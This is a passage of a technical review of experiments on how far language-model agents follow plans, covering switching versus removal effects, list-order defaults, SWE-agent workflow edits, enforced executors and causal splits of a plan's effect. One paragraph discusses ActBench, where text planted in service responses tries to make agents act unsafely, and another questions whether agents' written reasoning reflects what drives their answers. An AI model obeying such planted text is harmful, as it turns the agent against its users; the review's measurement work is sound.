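The agent gave up A almost completely when the plan put B first, but it carried on much as before when the A plan was deleted. An experimenter who tried only the deletion might conclude that the agent had barely used the plan. Li, Ning and Kong call this mistake the default trap.

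The removal effect also has a ceiling, $R_A \leq 1 - p_A(\varnothing)$, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If an agent picks A 84.90 percent of the time by default, the A plan can add at most 15.10 points. On the Airline tasks, Luna followed the A plan almost every time, but the removal effect was only 9.82 points because the maximum was 10.71.

Deleting the B plan would have given the opposite impression. On Retail, Luna looked up B in 94.01 percent of windows under the B plan and in 2.60 percent without a plan, so $R_B$ was 91.41 points. The removal test gives 6 points or 91 for the same agent on the same tasks, depending on which of two nearly identical texts the experimenter deletes. The pattern was similar in all six combinations of tasks and model:

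| Tasks and model | A chosen, A plan (%) | A chosen, no plan (%) | A chosen, B plan (%) | $D_A$ | $R_A$ | $R_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 90.9 | 84.9 | 0.3 | 90.6 | 6.0 | 91.4 |
| Retail, Mini | 81.3 | 75.5 | 4.4 | 76.8 | 5.7 | 76.3 |
| Airline, Luna | 99.1 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| Airline, Mini | 95.5 | 71.4 | 2.7 | 92.9 | 24.1 | 92.0 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 85.4 | 66.7 | 18.1 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 48.6 |
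| AgentDojo, Mini | 87.5 | 66.7 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 20.8 | 57.6 |

The removal effect of 6 points is still the right number for a developer deciding whether to pay for a planner that always writes the A plan, because the plan makes only that much difference. A user who edits the plan and expects the agent to follow the edited version needs the switching effect.

Removing the plan can also change how often windows end in neither A nor B. In Airline, 28.57 percent of Mini's windows ended in neither without a plan, compared with 5.36 percent under the B plan. This difference accounts for 23.21 points of Mini's 91.96-point removal effect for B. The other 68.75 points come from A, which was also more common without a plan.

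The switching effects are well above the noise. Two runs with the same plan ended in different outcomes in about 5 percent of pairs for Luna on Retail and 13 percent for Mini. The highest rate was 18 percent, for Mini under the B plan on AgentDojo. One run with the plan and one without are not enough to detect a 6-point removal effect, but a 90-point switching effect is easy to detect. Because several tasks can involve the same customer, Li, Ning and Kong resampled whole customers to estimate the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for Luna's $D_A$ on Retail was 82.67 to 97.47 points.

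The selection of tasks made a larger difference. Luna's switching effect was 98.75 points in the 20 archived Retail dialogues and 75.69 in the 36 Retail tasks that the experimenters added by searching for suitable pairs of lookups. The averages in the table therefore depend on the mix of tasks.

### Where the default comes from

A default need not reflect any judgement about which lookup is better. To test this, Li, Ning and Kong took 20 Retail and 20 Airline tasks that require the agent to work through a customer's list of orders or reservations. A was the first record in the list and B was the last. They then reversed the list and changed nothing else. They tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alongside the two OpenAI models, with three repeats of every combination, for a total of 2,160 windows.

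Without a plan, reversing the list cut the share of windows in which the agent chose A by 63.3 to 98.3 points. On Retail, Luna's share fell from 96.7 percent to zero because it was opening whichever order came first. The switching effect was the same in both list orders, at 100 points for five of the six combinations of tasks and model and 96.7 for Mini on Airline. But reversing the list changed Luna's removal effects on Retail, raising $R_A$ from 3.3 to 100 points and lowering $R_B$ from 100 to zero. An experimenter who relied on removal could therefore find either a negligible effect or the largest possible one, depending on how the customer's orders were sorted.

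This experiment also edits the plan at a better point than the original Retail and Airline runs. A program completed the identity and account lookups before the agent received a plan, so both plans followed the same recorded lookups. The large switching effects therefore do not depend on the agent gathering different information before it chose.

Removing the plan also made agents less likely to look anything up. Of the 720 windows without a plan, 88 (12%) ended with a reply and no tool call, compared with 9 of the 1,440 windows with a plan (0.6%).

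*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a similar habit in how models pick tools. When two tools had identical descriptions, two of the models chose the first one listed 72 percentage points more often. Order mattered most when the descriptions gave the agent no other basis for choosing. The lookups in the list-reversal experiment are somewhat similar by design, since both are useful and neither has to come first. Order effects should therefore be weaker where the agent has a real reason to prefer one record. Other defaults don't depend on list order, such as the workflows that coding agents learn in training.

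Randomising the order does not quite solve the problem. Luna's two default rates on Retail average 48 percent, which looks like indifference, although the agent followed the list every time it opened a record. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* about the same misleading result in shopping agents, where a preference for the first product averages out to 50 percent.

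They also found that choice rates near 100 percent hide differences in how strongly cues influence the agent. With each of six kinds of sales cue, such as a claim that a product is a best-seller, the agent chose the product with the cue at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal. Buecheler and colleagues then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The increase needed ranged from 1.6 percent for the weakest cue to 21.4 percent for the strongest. Similarly, a switching effect of 100 points under both list orders shows that the agent followed the plan in both, but the plan's influence may still have been stronger under one order. To find out, an experimenter would have to make the lookup that the plan puts first gradually less attractive, for instance by making it slower or more expensive, and see when the agent stops following the plan.

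### When the agent sticks to its default

The hotel task was an exception. Luna looked up prices first in all five runs with the wording above, including the two in which the plan put ratings first. The price limit may be the reason, since an agent that has to discard hotels over budget has a reason to check prices first. Switching effects were smaller across the AgentDojo tasks than in customer service, and Gemini's was only 35 points in a follow-up with full plans.

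In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the strength of an existing preference affects this kind of resistance. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They stopped it at 240 points in its reasoning, recorded the probability of each move, and added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. Then they made it choose a move immediately.

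The added sentence switched the agent's choice every time when the move it had eventually made in the original run had a probability below 70 percent. When that probability was 95 percent or higher, the sentence switched the choice in 62.5 percent of cases. These rates exclude cases where the second choice was itself the eventual move. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases, so most of the effect came from the content of the added sentence.

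This edit differs from a change of plan because the new sentence asserts an answer inside the model's own reasoning, and the model cannot think again before it acts. In a maze, the second choice may also be a bad move, so some of the resistance is presumably justified. But the result suggests that an experimenter should estimate the default separately for each task. An average default of 85 percent could come from a mix of tasks where the agent is nearly certain and tasks where it is undecided, and the same edit would probably work better where it is undecided.

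### How much of the plan matters

If changing one word redirects an agent, the rest of the plan may be unnecessary. Li, Ning and Kong tested this on 60 of their tasks, with all three models and 3,240 new windows. Each run had the full A or B plan, only its opening sentence about priority, a *neutral* plan, or no plan. The neutral plan kept the surrounding guidance but replaced the opening sentence with a reminder that favoured neither lookup.

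Single sentences produced switching effects of 86.7 to 100 points on Retail and Airline, compared with 80 to 100 for the full plans. Measured by choices of B, Mini's switching effect on Retail was 10 points larger with the sentence alone. On Airline, Luna and Mini showed somewhat larger effects with the full plan, but the intervals for those differences include or touch zero. There is little sign that a plan's later steps add to the agent's compliance at this choice, which is perhaps unsurprising because the choice concerns only the first item. This comparison does not test whether those steps guide later calls.

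The results with the neutral plan make the effect of removing a plan hard to interpret. On the Airline tasks, Mini chose A 26.7 points more often with the neutral plan than with no plan, although nothing in the neutral plan favoured A. The interval is wide, from 8.3 to 46.7 points. In the original study, removing the A plan from Mini on Airline had an effect of 24.1 points. The two figures come from different samples of tasks, so they can't be subtracted, but the surrounding guidance could account for much of the removal effect. Switching plans avoids this problem because both plans contain the same guidance.

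The models may have followed these texts simply as instructions rather than as plans. The plans arrived as developer messages, which application makers use to tell the model what to do. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives a developer's message precedence over a conflicting one from the user, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes authority levels for all instructions. A model that follows a developer message may therefore be deferring to its source, whereas a plan that the agent wrote itself or read in a file has no comparable authority. The switching effects are strong evidence that these models obey an instruction about what to look up first, but weaker evidence that agents stick to their own plans.

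### From the first lookup to the finished task

Li, Ning and Kong also let the agents finish 40 of the tasks, again with three models, three conditions and three repeats, for 1,080 complete runs. The agents could now change orders and reservations in the simulation. On Retail, Luna's switching effect at the first choice was 93.3 points, but it completed 77.8 percent of tasks under the A plan and 75.6 percent under the B plan, compared with 80.0 percent without a plan. On Airline, Gemini always followed the plan's priority, a switching effect of 100 points, but it completed 30.8 percent of tasks under the A plan, the same rate as without a plan.

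Across all models and tasks, adding a plan changed the success rate by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points. Both extremes come from AgentDojo, where each rate is based on 12 tasks run three times. Gemini finished all 36 runs without a plan and 29 under the B plan, while Mini went from 27 to 30 under either plan. For Retail and Airline, all twelve intervals include or touch zero, but they are wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss. The clearest change was in token use. Gemini used about 91,000 tokens per Airline task without a plan and 134,000 to 139,000 with one.

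The plans stayed in the agent's context throughout these runs, so a difference in success between the A plan and the B plan could come from the agent rereading the plan at a later step rather than from the first lookup. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show how long an agent would keep to a priority it had to remember.

Models also did much of the preparation and some of the scoring. Luna helped write the plans it then carried out. In the follow-ups, Mini wrote and reviewed the plans, played the customer, and judged part of the outcome for five of the 15 Retail tasks. It was also one of the agents under test. If Mini tends to miss something, that could affect several of these roles at once. The label for the first choice is less vulnerable to this problem because a program mostly assigns it by matching the order number, flight or other target in the call.

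Success changed little partly because Li, Ning and Kong picked choices that should not matter much, since the agent can usually make the other lookup next. They kept 19 of AgentDojo's 20 travel tasks but only 4 of its 40 workspace tasks and 2 of its 16 banking tasks, partly because in many of the others one lookup depended on the result of another. Such choices suit a test of the first call, but they also let an agent follow the edited plan without giving anything up. Booking the 10:55 flight instead of the 14:15 one costs the user £70 and is hard to undo, so an agent might well hesitate over that edit even if it would readily check the ratings before the prices.

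## Changing the phases of a whole workflow

An agent can follow a plan to look up prices before ratings with almost no extra work, but a plan for repairing software can require much more, such as writing a test that reproduces the bug before changing any code. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues changed such plans one phase at a time. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code in a software project.

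SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. In *navigation* (N) the agent finds and reads the relevant files, in *reproduction* (R) it writes new tests that fail because of the bug, in *patching* (P) it edits the code, and in *validation* (V) it tests the repair. The experiment had eight settings:

| Setting | Phases in the plan |
|---|---|
| Standard | N, R, P, V |
| No plan | none |
| No reproduction | N, P, V |
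| No validation | N, R, P |
| Regression tests added | the project's existing tests, then N, R, P, V, then the existing tests again |
| Summary added | N, R, P, V, then a summary of the changes |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V |
| Reminder | N, R, P, V, repeated every five steps |

The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model. Most runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (problem reports) from real projects on GitHub. An issue counts as resolved if the agent's fix passes the benchmark's tests.

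Liu and colleagues put each plan in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the model's context) before the run began. They added only the reminders later. As in *AgentPerturb*, the results therefore show how a plan affects a whole run, not how an agent reacts to an edit at a particular step.

### Scoring a run against its plan

A program labels the agent's actions with phases, which turns a run into a sequence of letters. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ their number, and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Liu and colleagues define three scores between 0 and 1:

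$$\mathrm{PPC} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \mathrm{POC} = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \ldots, i_m)}{m}, \qquad \mathrm{PPF} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}.$$

*Phase compliance* (PPC) is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once. *Order compliance* (POC) uses $i_k$, the step at which the plan's $k$-th phase first occurs. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most numbers one can keep, reading from left to right, so that each is larger than the one before. *Phase fidelity* (PPF) falls when the run contains phases that are not in the plan. Overall plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

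$$\mathrm{PC} = (\mathrm{PPC} \cdot \mathrm{POC} \cdot \mathrm{PPF})^{1/3}.$$

In one of their examples, the agent spends steps 1 to 4 on reproduction, starts navigating at step 5, and patches the code at step 8. In the order of the plan (N, R, P, V), the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three terms, so the order score is 3/4. All four phases occur, and if the agent adds no others, overall compliance is $(1 \cdot 0.75 \cdot 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$. In another example, the agent reads some files, patches the code and submits. This run includes half the phases, so its order score is 2/4 and its overall score is about 0.63. Neither run resolved its issue.

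A skipped phase counts twice, because it lowers both the phase score and the order score. An unplanned phase counts only once, so an agent that adds the project's existing tests to the standard plan has a fidelity of 4/5 whether it runs them once or thirty times. The scores also don't measure the quality of the work, so editing the wrong file still counts as patching. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a more flexible method, in which a language model reads the whole run and grades adherence, with credit for following a revised plan. Fixed rules are cheaper and always give the same run the same score.

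### The workflow a model already has

With no plan, each model used a workflow that it had presumably learned in training. Devstral-small mostly went through all four standard phases in order, with some extra steps in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the standard plan, often skipping the reproduction phase. The two DeepSeek models largely went straight from navigation to patching. Every model resolved fewer issues than under the standard plan, but the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose own workflows were closest to that plan, and large for DeepSeek-R1.

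When the plan omitted reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still reproduced some bugs, but less consistently than with no plan, so the omission had some effect. With the reordered plan, Devstral-small still mostly reproduced bugs before patching them.

To check how little Devstral-small responded, we can score an imaginary run in which the agent always does N, R, P and V in that order and also runs the project's existing tests. The table compares this run's scores with the averages Liu and colleagues report for Devstral-small on issues it resolved.

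| Plan in the prompt | Compliance of the unchanging run | Devstral-small's average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Reordered | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| No validation | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| No reproduction | 0.84 | 0.80 |

An agent that ignored all of these edits would have had nearly the same compliance scores, all of them 0.84 or higher. The scores fall between rows because the standard of comparison changes, even if the agent's behaviour does not. Counting how often a phase occurs under each plan is a better way to measure an edit's effect.

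An agent can also appear to follow a changed plan when it is only doing what it does by default. Under the reordered plan, DeepSeek-V3 often went directly from navigation to patching, as instructed, but this was also its default behaviour. It resolved 196 issues instead of 191, and this small gain disappeared when the experimenters kept only issues with stable outcomes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small both did slightly worse without a plan and noticeably worse when the plan left out reproduction. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, which it used to catch and correct bad patches. Incomplete plans probably do more harm because they discourage the model from doing the omitted phase, whereas a model with no plan is free to use its own workflow. But DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation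 anyway, did only slightly worse when the plan omitted it, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

Adding useful phases did not reliably help either. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran existing tests, so telling them to do so changed little. DeepSeek-V3 got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long test output at the start distracted it, and that it worked on the test environment instead of finding the bug. The plan seems to have hurt performance mostly through an observation, the output of the one extra call it added.

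The standard plan sometimes kept the agent from resolving an issue. Without a plan, each of the four models resolved 11 to 34 issues that it had failed to resolve with the standard plan. After a check for chance differences, 4 to 16 per model remained. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch without success. With no plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The model may also have seen the fix in its training data, in which case it would not have needed to reproduce the bug.

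### When an edit breaks the agent

When the reproduction phase was removed from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls on 349 issues, writing them as plain text instead of in the format SWE-agent expects. These errors had nothing to do with reproducing bugs, and they repeated until the software ended the run.

The edit clearly changed what the agent did. But the plan didn't mention the format of tool calls, and a model could follow or ignore the shorter list of phases without changing that format. So a difference in behaviour between two plans shows that the text matters, but not that the agent is using it as a plan. This is even clearer in the summary setting, where the only addition comes at the very end of the job. Malformed calls still occurred on 413 issues, and many of those runs never got near the end.

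Compliance scores can hide this kind of failure. With validation removed from the plan, DeepSeek-R1's unresolved runs contained on average only 20 percent of the planned phases but had a perfect phase fidelity of 1.00, because an agent that breaks down early has no time to add unplanned phases. The score treated these runs as following the instruction to leave out validation, although the agent usually stopped before there was anything to validate. Experimenters should therefore count invalid calls separately, as *The Default Trap* does with its ERROR outcome.

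Liu and colleagues speculate that DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded short-term results too much, but don't test this. It would help to know whether a reworded standard plan also causes malformed calls. If so, the model may be sensitive to almost any change in its prompt, and the missing phase may be irrelevant.

### Reminders and repeated runs

As file contents, error messages and earlier thoughts accumulate in the context, they can draw a model's attention away from the plan at the top. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the standard plan every five steps. They report that these reminders improved the success rate of all four models and kept agents from wandering into unrelated directories. DeepSeek-V3's average compliance with the plan rose from 0.83 to 0.85 in resolved runs and from 0.81 to 0.83 in unresolved ones. They write that the other models' compliance stayed about the same.

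DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to reconcile with an improvement for every model. Its unresolved runs had an average compliance of 0.72 under the standard plan and 0.42 with reminders, and the share of planned phases they contained fell from 68 to 28 percent. This looks like the early breakdowns in the other edited settings, although a reminder doesn't alter the plan's wording. The inserted messages may have disrupted the model's tool calls, or something besides the plan may have differed between the batches of runs.

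For the other three models, the reminders are the study's best evidence that an advisory plan can help during a run. It is unclear what helped, because a reminder repeats the list of phases but also interrupts the agent and draws its attention back to the repair. A control message that repeated only the problem report would show whether the plan's content mattered.

Chance also affects all these comparisons. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found statistically significant differences between the runs. Only some of the benchmark's issues had the same outcome, resolved or unresolved, in all three runs: 401 for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. When they compared the other plans on those issues alone, the main patterns remained.

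This filter removes much of the noise but can introduce a bias. An agent with an 80 percent chance of resolving an issue will succeed three times in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The issue then counts as stable, but the agent still has a 20 percent chance of failing on the next run, even with the same plan. Another plan can only look equal or worse on issues the agent always resolved under the standard plan, and equal or better on issues it never resolved. A fourth run with the standard plan would show how much of the difference comes from this selection.

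The results on SWE-bench Pro are weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues began with 266 Python issues, but the models resolved so few that the comparison covers only the 31 that at least one model had resolved under the standard plan. That choice favours the standard plan in any comparison of success rates. Average compliance across all settings was 13 percent lower than on SWE-bench Verified. The DeepSeek models in particular went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. Most agents still skipped reproduction, so they again scored fairly well on compliance with the plan that omitted it.

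### Compliance and success

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied slightly more in resolved runs than in unresolved ones. Average compliance was 0.92 against 0.90 for Devstral-small and 0.76 against 0.72 for DeepSeek-R1, and both differences are statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in unresolved runs (0.77) than in resolved ones (0.75), but this could easily be chance.

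Even a clear correlation would not show that compliance caused success. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction when the problem report contained enough information to locate the bug, and it followed the plan more closely on harder issues. Difficulty therefore affected both its compliance and its chance of success. On hard issues alone, the relation reversed, with compliance of 0.83 in resolved runs and 0.68 in unresolved ones, although the benchmark has only 42 issues that take a programmer one to four hours. An agent that runs into trouble may also run out of steps before it reaches validation, so failure can itself lower the compliance score.

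Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal during execution and training rather than as a goal to maximise. A sudden drop in compliance can alert a developer that an agent has skipped its tests. The developer would need to compare plans to find out whether the plan would have prevented that, or whether the tests would have helped.

### How often agents keep to their own plans

SWE-agent's developers wrote its plan. In the Plan+ReAct agent built by Oota and colleagues, the model writes its own plan, but nothing forces it to follow that plan. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified, with three repeats of each combination.

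They report that 22 to 45 percent of runs kept the declared structure on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, except for Gemma on SWE-bench, where the figure was 12.1 percent. A run fails if any checkable step is missing or out of order. Extra steps are allowed, so an agent whose plan mentions one countertop still passes if it has to visit two.

Agents passed less often on longer plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's pass rate fell from 36.7 percent for plans of four or five steps to 21.4 percent for plans of six or seven, and Gemma's fell from 49.6 to 4.8 percent. Passing requires carrying out every step in order, so each added step makes it harder, even if the agent is no more likely to miss any one step. An agent with a constant 80 percent chance of carrying out each step in order would pass on 33 to 41 percent of the shorter plans and 21 to 26 percent of the longer ones. This effect is enough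 to explain DeepSeek-V4's decline but not Gemma's.

WebArena was the exception, but the paper gives two sets of figures for it. According to the text, 65.6 to 69.1 percent of runs kept their structure, and the plans were short, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. The detailed table gives 42.2 to 67.9 percent and an average of 5.1 to 6.7 steps. If the table is right, short plans can't explain the exception. DeepSeek-V4 kept 64.1 percent of its six- and seven-step plans on WebArena, three times its share on ALFWorld.

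The percentages also depend on what counts as keeping a plan, which people find ambiguous. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 percent of them, a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35. The checker agreed with each person about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. A more basic problem is that the checker compares an agent's actions with its first plan, but many of the plans were *sequential*, which means the agent is explicitly allowed to revise the remaining steps after each result. An agent that revised its plan sensibly could therefore fail the check.

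### What enforcing the plan adds

Oota and colleagues compared the advisory version with four executors that enforce a plan's structure. The *predefined* executor follows a fixed plan, the *hierarchical* one hands subgoals to workers, and the *sequential* one revises its list as results come in. The *search* executor writes up to four competing plans, tries each in a fresh copy of the environment, and has a model judge the results. The table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates in percent when every task used the same executor.

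| Benchmark | No plan | Advisory plan | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |

The most striking result is on ALFWorld, where the success rate rose from 48 percent with an advisory plan to 92 percent with search, the best of the four executors. When the program used the approach the model had declared for each task, the success rate was 72.1 percent. The model's choices did no better than assigning the same mix of approaches to tasks at random.

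Better plans do not seem to explain the gain. A second model rated DeepSeek-V4's advisory plans on ALFWorld higher than the search plans, with averages of 2.84 and 2.53 out of 3, but its ratings had almost no relation to success on individual tasks.

Search also makes several attempts at each task, 3.3 on average for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld. To test whether the extra attempts alone could explain the gain, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same kind of judge pick a result. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 52.6 percent of tasks this way, and would have reached only 60.0 percent with a perfect judge that picked a successful run whenever there was one. Extra attempts therefore explain only a small part of its gain. They explain more of the gain for Qwen, which reached 66.4 percent with the judge and would have reached 75.8 percent with a perfect one, compared with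 79.6 percent for search. On SWE-bench, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search for both models.

The hierarchical executor makes a single attempt, so its 84.0 percent on ALFWorld is better evidence that the way the program organises the work matters. It uses more model calls and more text than the advisory version, but Oota and colleagues argue that volume alone cannot explain the result, because search used less text than the hierarchical executor on ALFWorld and succeeded more often. The predefined executor comes closest to simply enforcing a written plan, and its results are much less impressive. For DeepSeek-V4, it beat the advisory version by 7.6 points on ALFWorld and about one point on SWE-bench, but was 10 points worse on WebArena, where following a fixed list may hurt performance.

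It is also unclear how much of the plan these executors enforce. On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the prompts for the predefined, hierarchical and search executors label the assigned step or plan a "HINT" and tell the model to ignore it if the task needs something else. The program controls which step the model receives next, but the model still decides what to do. The hierarchical workers also receive the original task with every step, much as SWE-agent received reminders of its plan. Some of the gain could come from that repetition or from dividing a long job into short ones. Testing an executor that divided the work the same way but sent only the original task each time would separate these effects from the effect of the plan's content.

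With DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench, the hierarchical executor had the highest success rate of the four, but the later steps of its plans can hardly have been responsible. Its plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which the agent completed an average of 2.0 within its budget. The sequential executor completed every step it planned but resolved fewer issues.

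## Separating the plan's influence from that of observations

By the time an agent reaches the later steps of its plan, the plan has already influenced much of what the agent reads. Suppose the travel plan has a heading that sets a priority for the whole trip, and the experimenter changes it from "Keep costs down" to "Save time" after the flight search. In both versions, step three is "Book the flight that suits the priority" and step five is "Find a way from the airport to the hotel". With the original heading, the agent usually looks up the metro at step five, but with the new one it books the £210 flight, writes to the hotel and looks up a taxi. The new heading may have led the model to the taxi directly. But the model had also just read a £210 booking and its own thought about saving time, and may have continued in the same way.

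### Two routes from the plan to a later call

A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. With $p$ for the plan, $a_3$ for the booking, $o_3$ for its confirmation and $a_5$ for the transport lookup, the graph contains two routes from the plan to the lookup:

$$p \to a_3 \to o_3 \to a_5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \to a_5.$$

On the longer route, the plan changes the booking, the booking changes the environment, and the model reads the result. On the shorter route, the model rereads the heading when it chooses the transport. The model also reads its own earlier calls and thoughts, which adds arrows within the history, but it is simplest to start by treating the history as one thing.

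*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) models whole agent runs in this way to find the step that caused a failure. The software can resample the action at a step, force a particular action, replace an observation, edit the history or swap the model, and the agent then makes all its later choices again. A plan edit is an edit to the history in this scheme.

Recorded runs alone cannot separate the plan's influence from that of observations, because the two change together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a similar problem with ActBench, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to make agents do something unsafe. Responses from online services delivered the planted text in 84.9 percent of the successful attacks they could classify, but also in 84.6 percent of the classified tasks, so the high share among successful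 attacks does not show that agents are especially easy to mislead through such responses. After adjustment, the odds ratio for service responses was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference in either direction.

A match between an agent's text and its actions doesn't show that the text influenced the actions either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) studies driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. It defines a model's reasoning as faithful if the camera image influences the steering only through that reasoning. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should turn right. A faithful model always produces reasoning consistent with its steering, but an unfaithful one can too, by computing the steering directly from the image and writing reasoning that happens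 to agree.

A tool-using agent's observations should usually be able to affect its calls directly, as well as through its plan. If a flight search returns no seats, the agent should react even if its plan has no step for that case. The experimenter therefore wants to know how much each route contributes.

### Total and direct effects

The *total effect* of a plan edit on a later call is the difference in that call's probability between live continuations under the two plans. The *direct effect* is the difference when the model reads the same frozen history under both. Write $\pi(a \mid q, p, h)$ for the probability of call $a$, and $H(p)$ for the distribution of histories that the agent produces under plan $p$. Then

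$$Q(p_i, p_j) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim H(p_j)}\left[\pi(a \mid q, p_i, h)\right]$$

is the chance of the call when the model reads plan $p_i$ with histories from runs under plan $p_j$. With the original plan $p$ and the edited plan $p'$,

$$\text{total effect} = Q(p, p) - Q(p', p'), \qquad \text{direct effect} = Q(p, p) - Q(p', p).$$

At the first call after the edit, both branches share one history and the two effects are equal.

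A user who corrects a plan and lets the agent continue wants to know the total effect. A developer deciding whether to keep the plan in the agent's context after step three needs to know the direct effect, because the earlier calls happen either way.

The direct and indirect effects can even have opposite signs. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. These effects could nearly cancel, so a study that measured only the total effect could find almost none. Similarly, the heading "Save time" might push the agent towards a taxi, while the earlier flight leaves the traveller enough time to take the metro. The agent would then look up the metro about as often as before, even though it had used the new heading.

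*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a small total effect. It tested an agent based on GPT-4o on questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. The software replaced the agent's first reasoning step with one that contradicted it, and the agent then regenerated all its later steps and its answer. Because the later steps could change too, this method estimates the total effect of the first step on the answer. A second model compared the new answer with the original, and a near-identical answer after a strong contradiction counted as a violation. The violation rate was 92 percent for general knowledge, 96 percent for science and 20 percent for mathematics.

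Khanzadeh also reports an overall rate of 76.7 percent from 30 audits, although the paper describes a set-up with 500 queries. The rates by subject cannot come from those 30 audits, because a rate of 96 percent requires at least 23 cases and a rate of 92 percent at least 12, for a total of at least 35.

Khanzadeh concludes from the unchanged answers that the reasoning is largely "Reasoning Theater" and that the models answer from memory. That may be true of well-known facts, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its first answer, which means it had read the inserted error and responded to it. A frozen version of the test, with the later steps kept as recorded and only the answer generated anew, would estimate the direct effect of the first step.

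Shah points out that when an agent redraws one step, it also redraws all the later ones. An early step unrelated to a failure can therefore seem to matter, because the agent gets another chance at the step that caused the failure. Comparing edited runs with unedited reruns avoids this problem when measuring a plan edit's total effect, since the agent redraws its later steps in both. Shah instead attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance, but tested this rule only on small artificial models with known answers.

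Restored branches can also match one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a benchmark whose tools fail at random, restored five copies of each, and continued them under a fixed program with no language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random-number generator, so all five copies went through the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Restoring that position removed the differences. The final scores matched in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

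### Crossing two plans with two histories

To separate the two routes, an experimenter can record histories under both plans and then show the model each plan with each set of histories. The table gives the chance that the agent looks up the metro at step five. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Histories from the original plan | Histories from the edited plan |
|---|---|---|
| **"Keep costs down" in context** | 0.90 | 0.35 |
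| **"Save time" in context** | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Live continuations give only the cells 0.90 and 0.10, so the total effect is

$$0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80.$$

The other two cells allow the experimenter to split it. Changing the plan first and then the history gives

$$0.80 = \underbrace{(0.90 - 0.60)}_{\text{plan: } 0.30} + \underbrace{(0.60 - 0.10)}_{\text{history: } 0.50},$$

while changing the history first gives

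$$0.80 = \underbrace{(0.90 - 0.35)}_{\text{history: } 0.55} + \underbrace{(0.35 - 0.10)}_{\text{plan: } 0.25}.$$

The plan's direct contribution is 0.30 with the original histories and 0.25 with the edited ones. The difference is the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of the plan depends on the history:

$$0.90 - 0.60 - 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.05.$$

Either way, roughly a third of the total effect comes from the model reading the heading at step five, and the rest comes through the history. The two figures for the plan are the effects of edits a user could make during the run. Changing the heading to "Save time" after the agent has booked the cheap flight lowers the chance of a metro lookup by 0.30, and changing it back to "Keep costs down" after the agent has booked the expensive flight raises the chance by 0.25.

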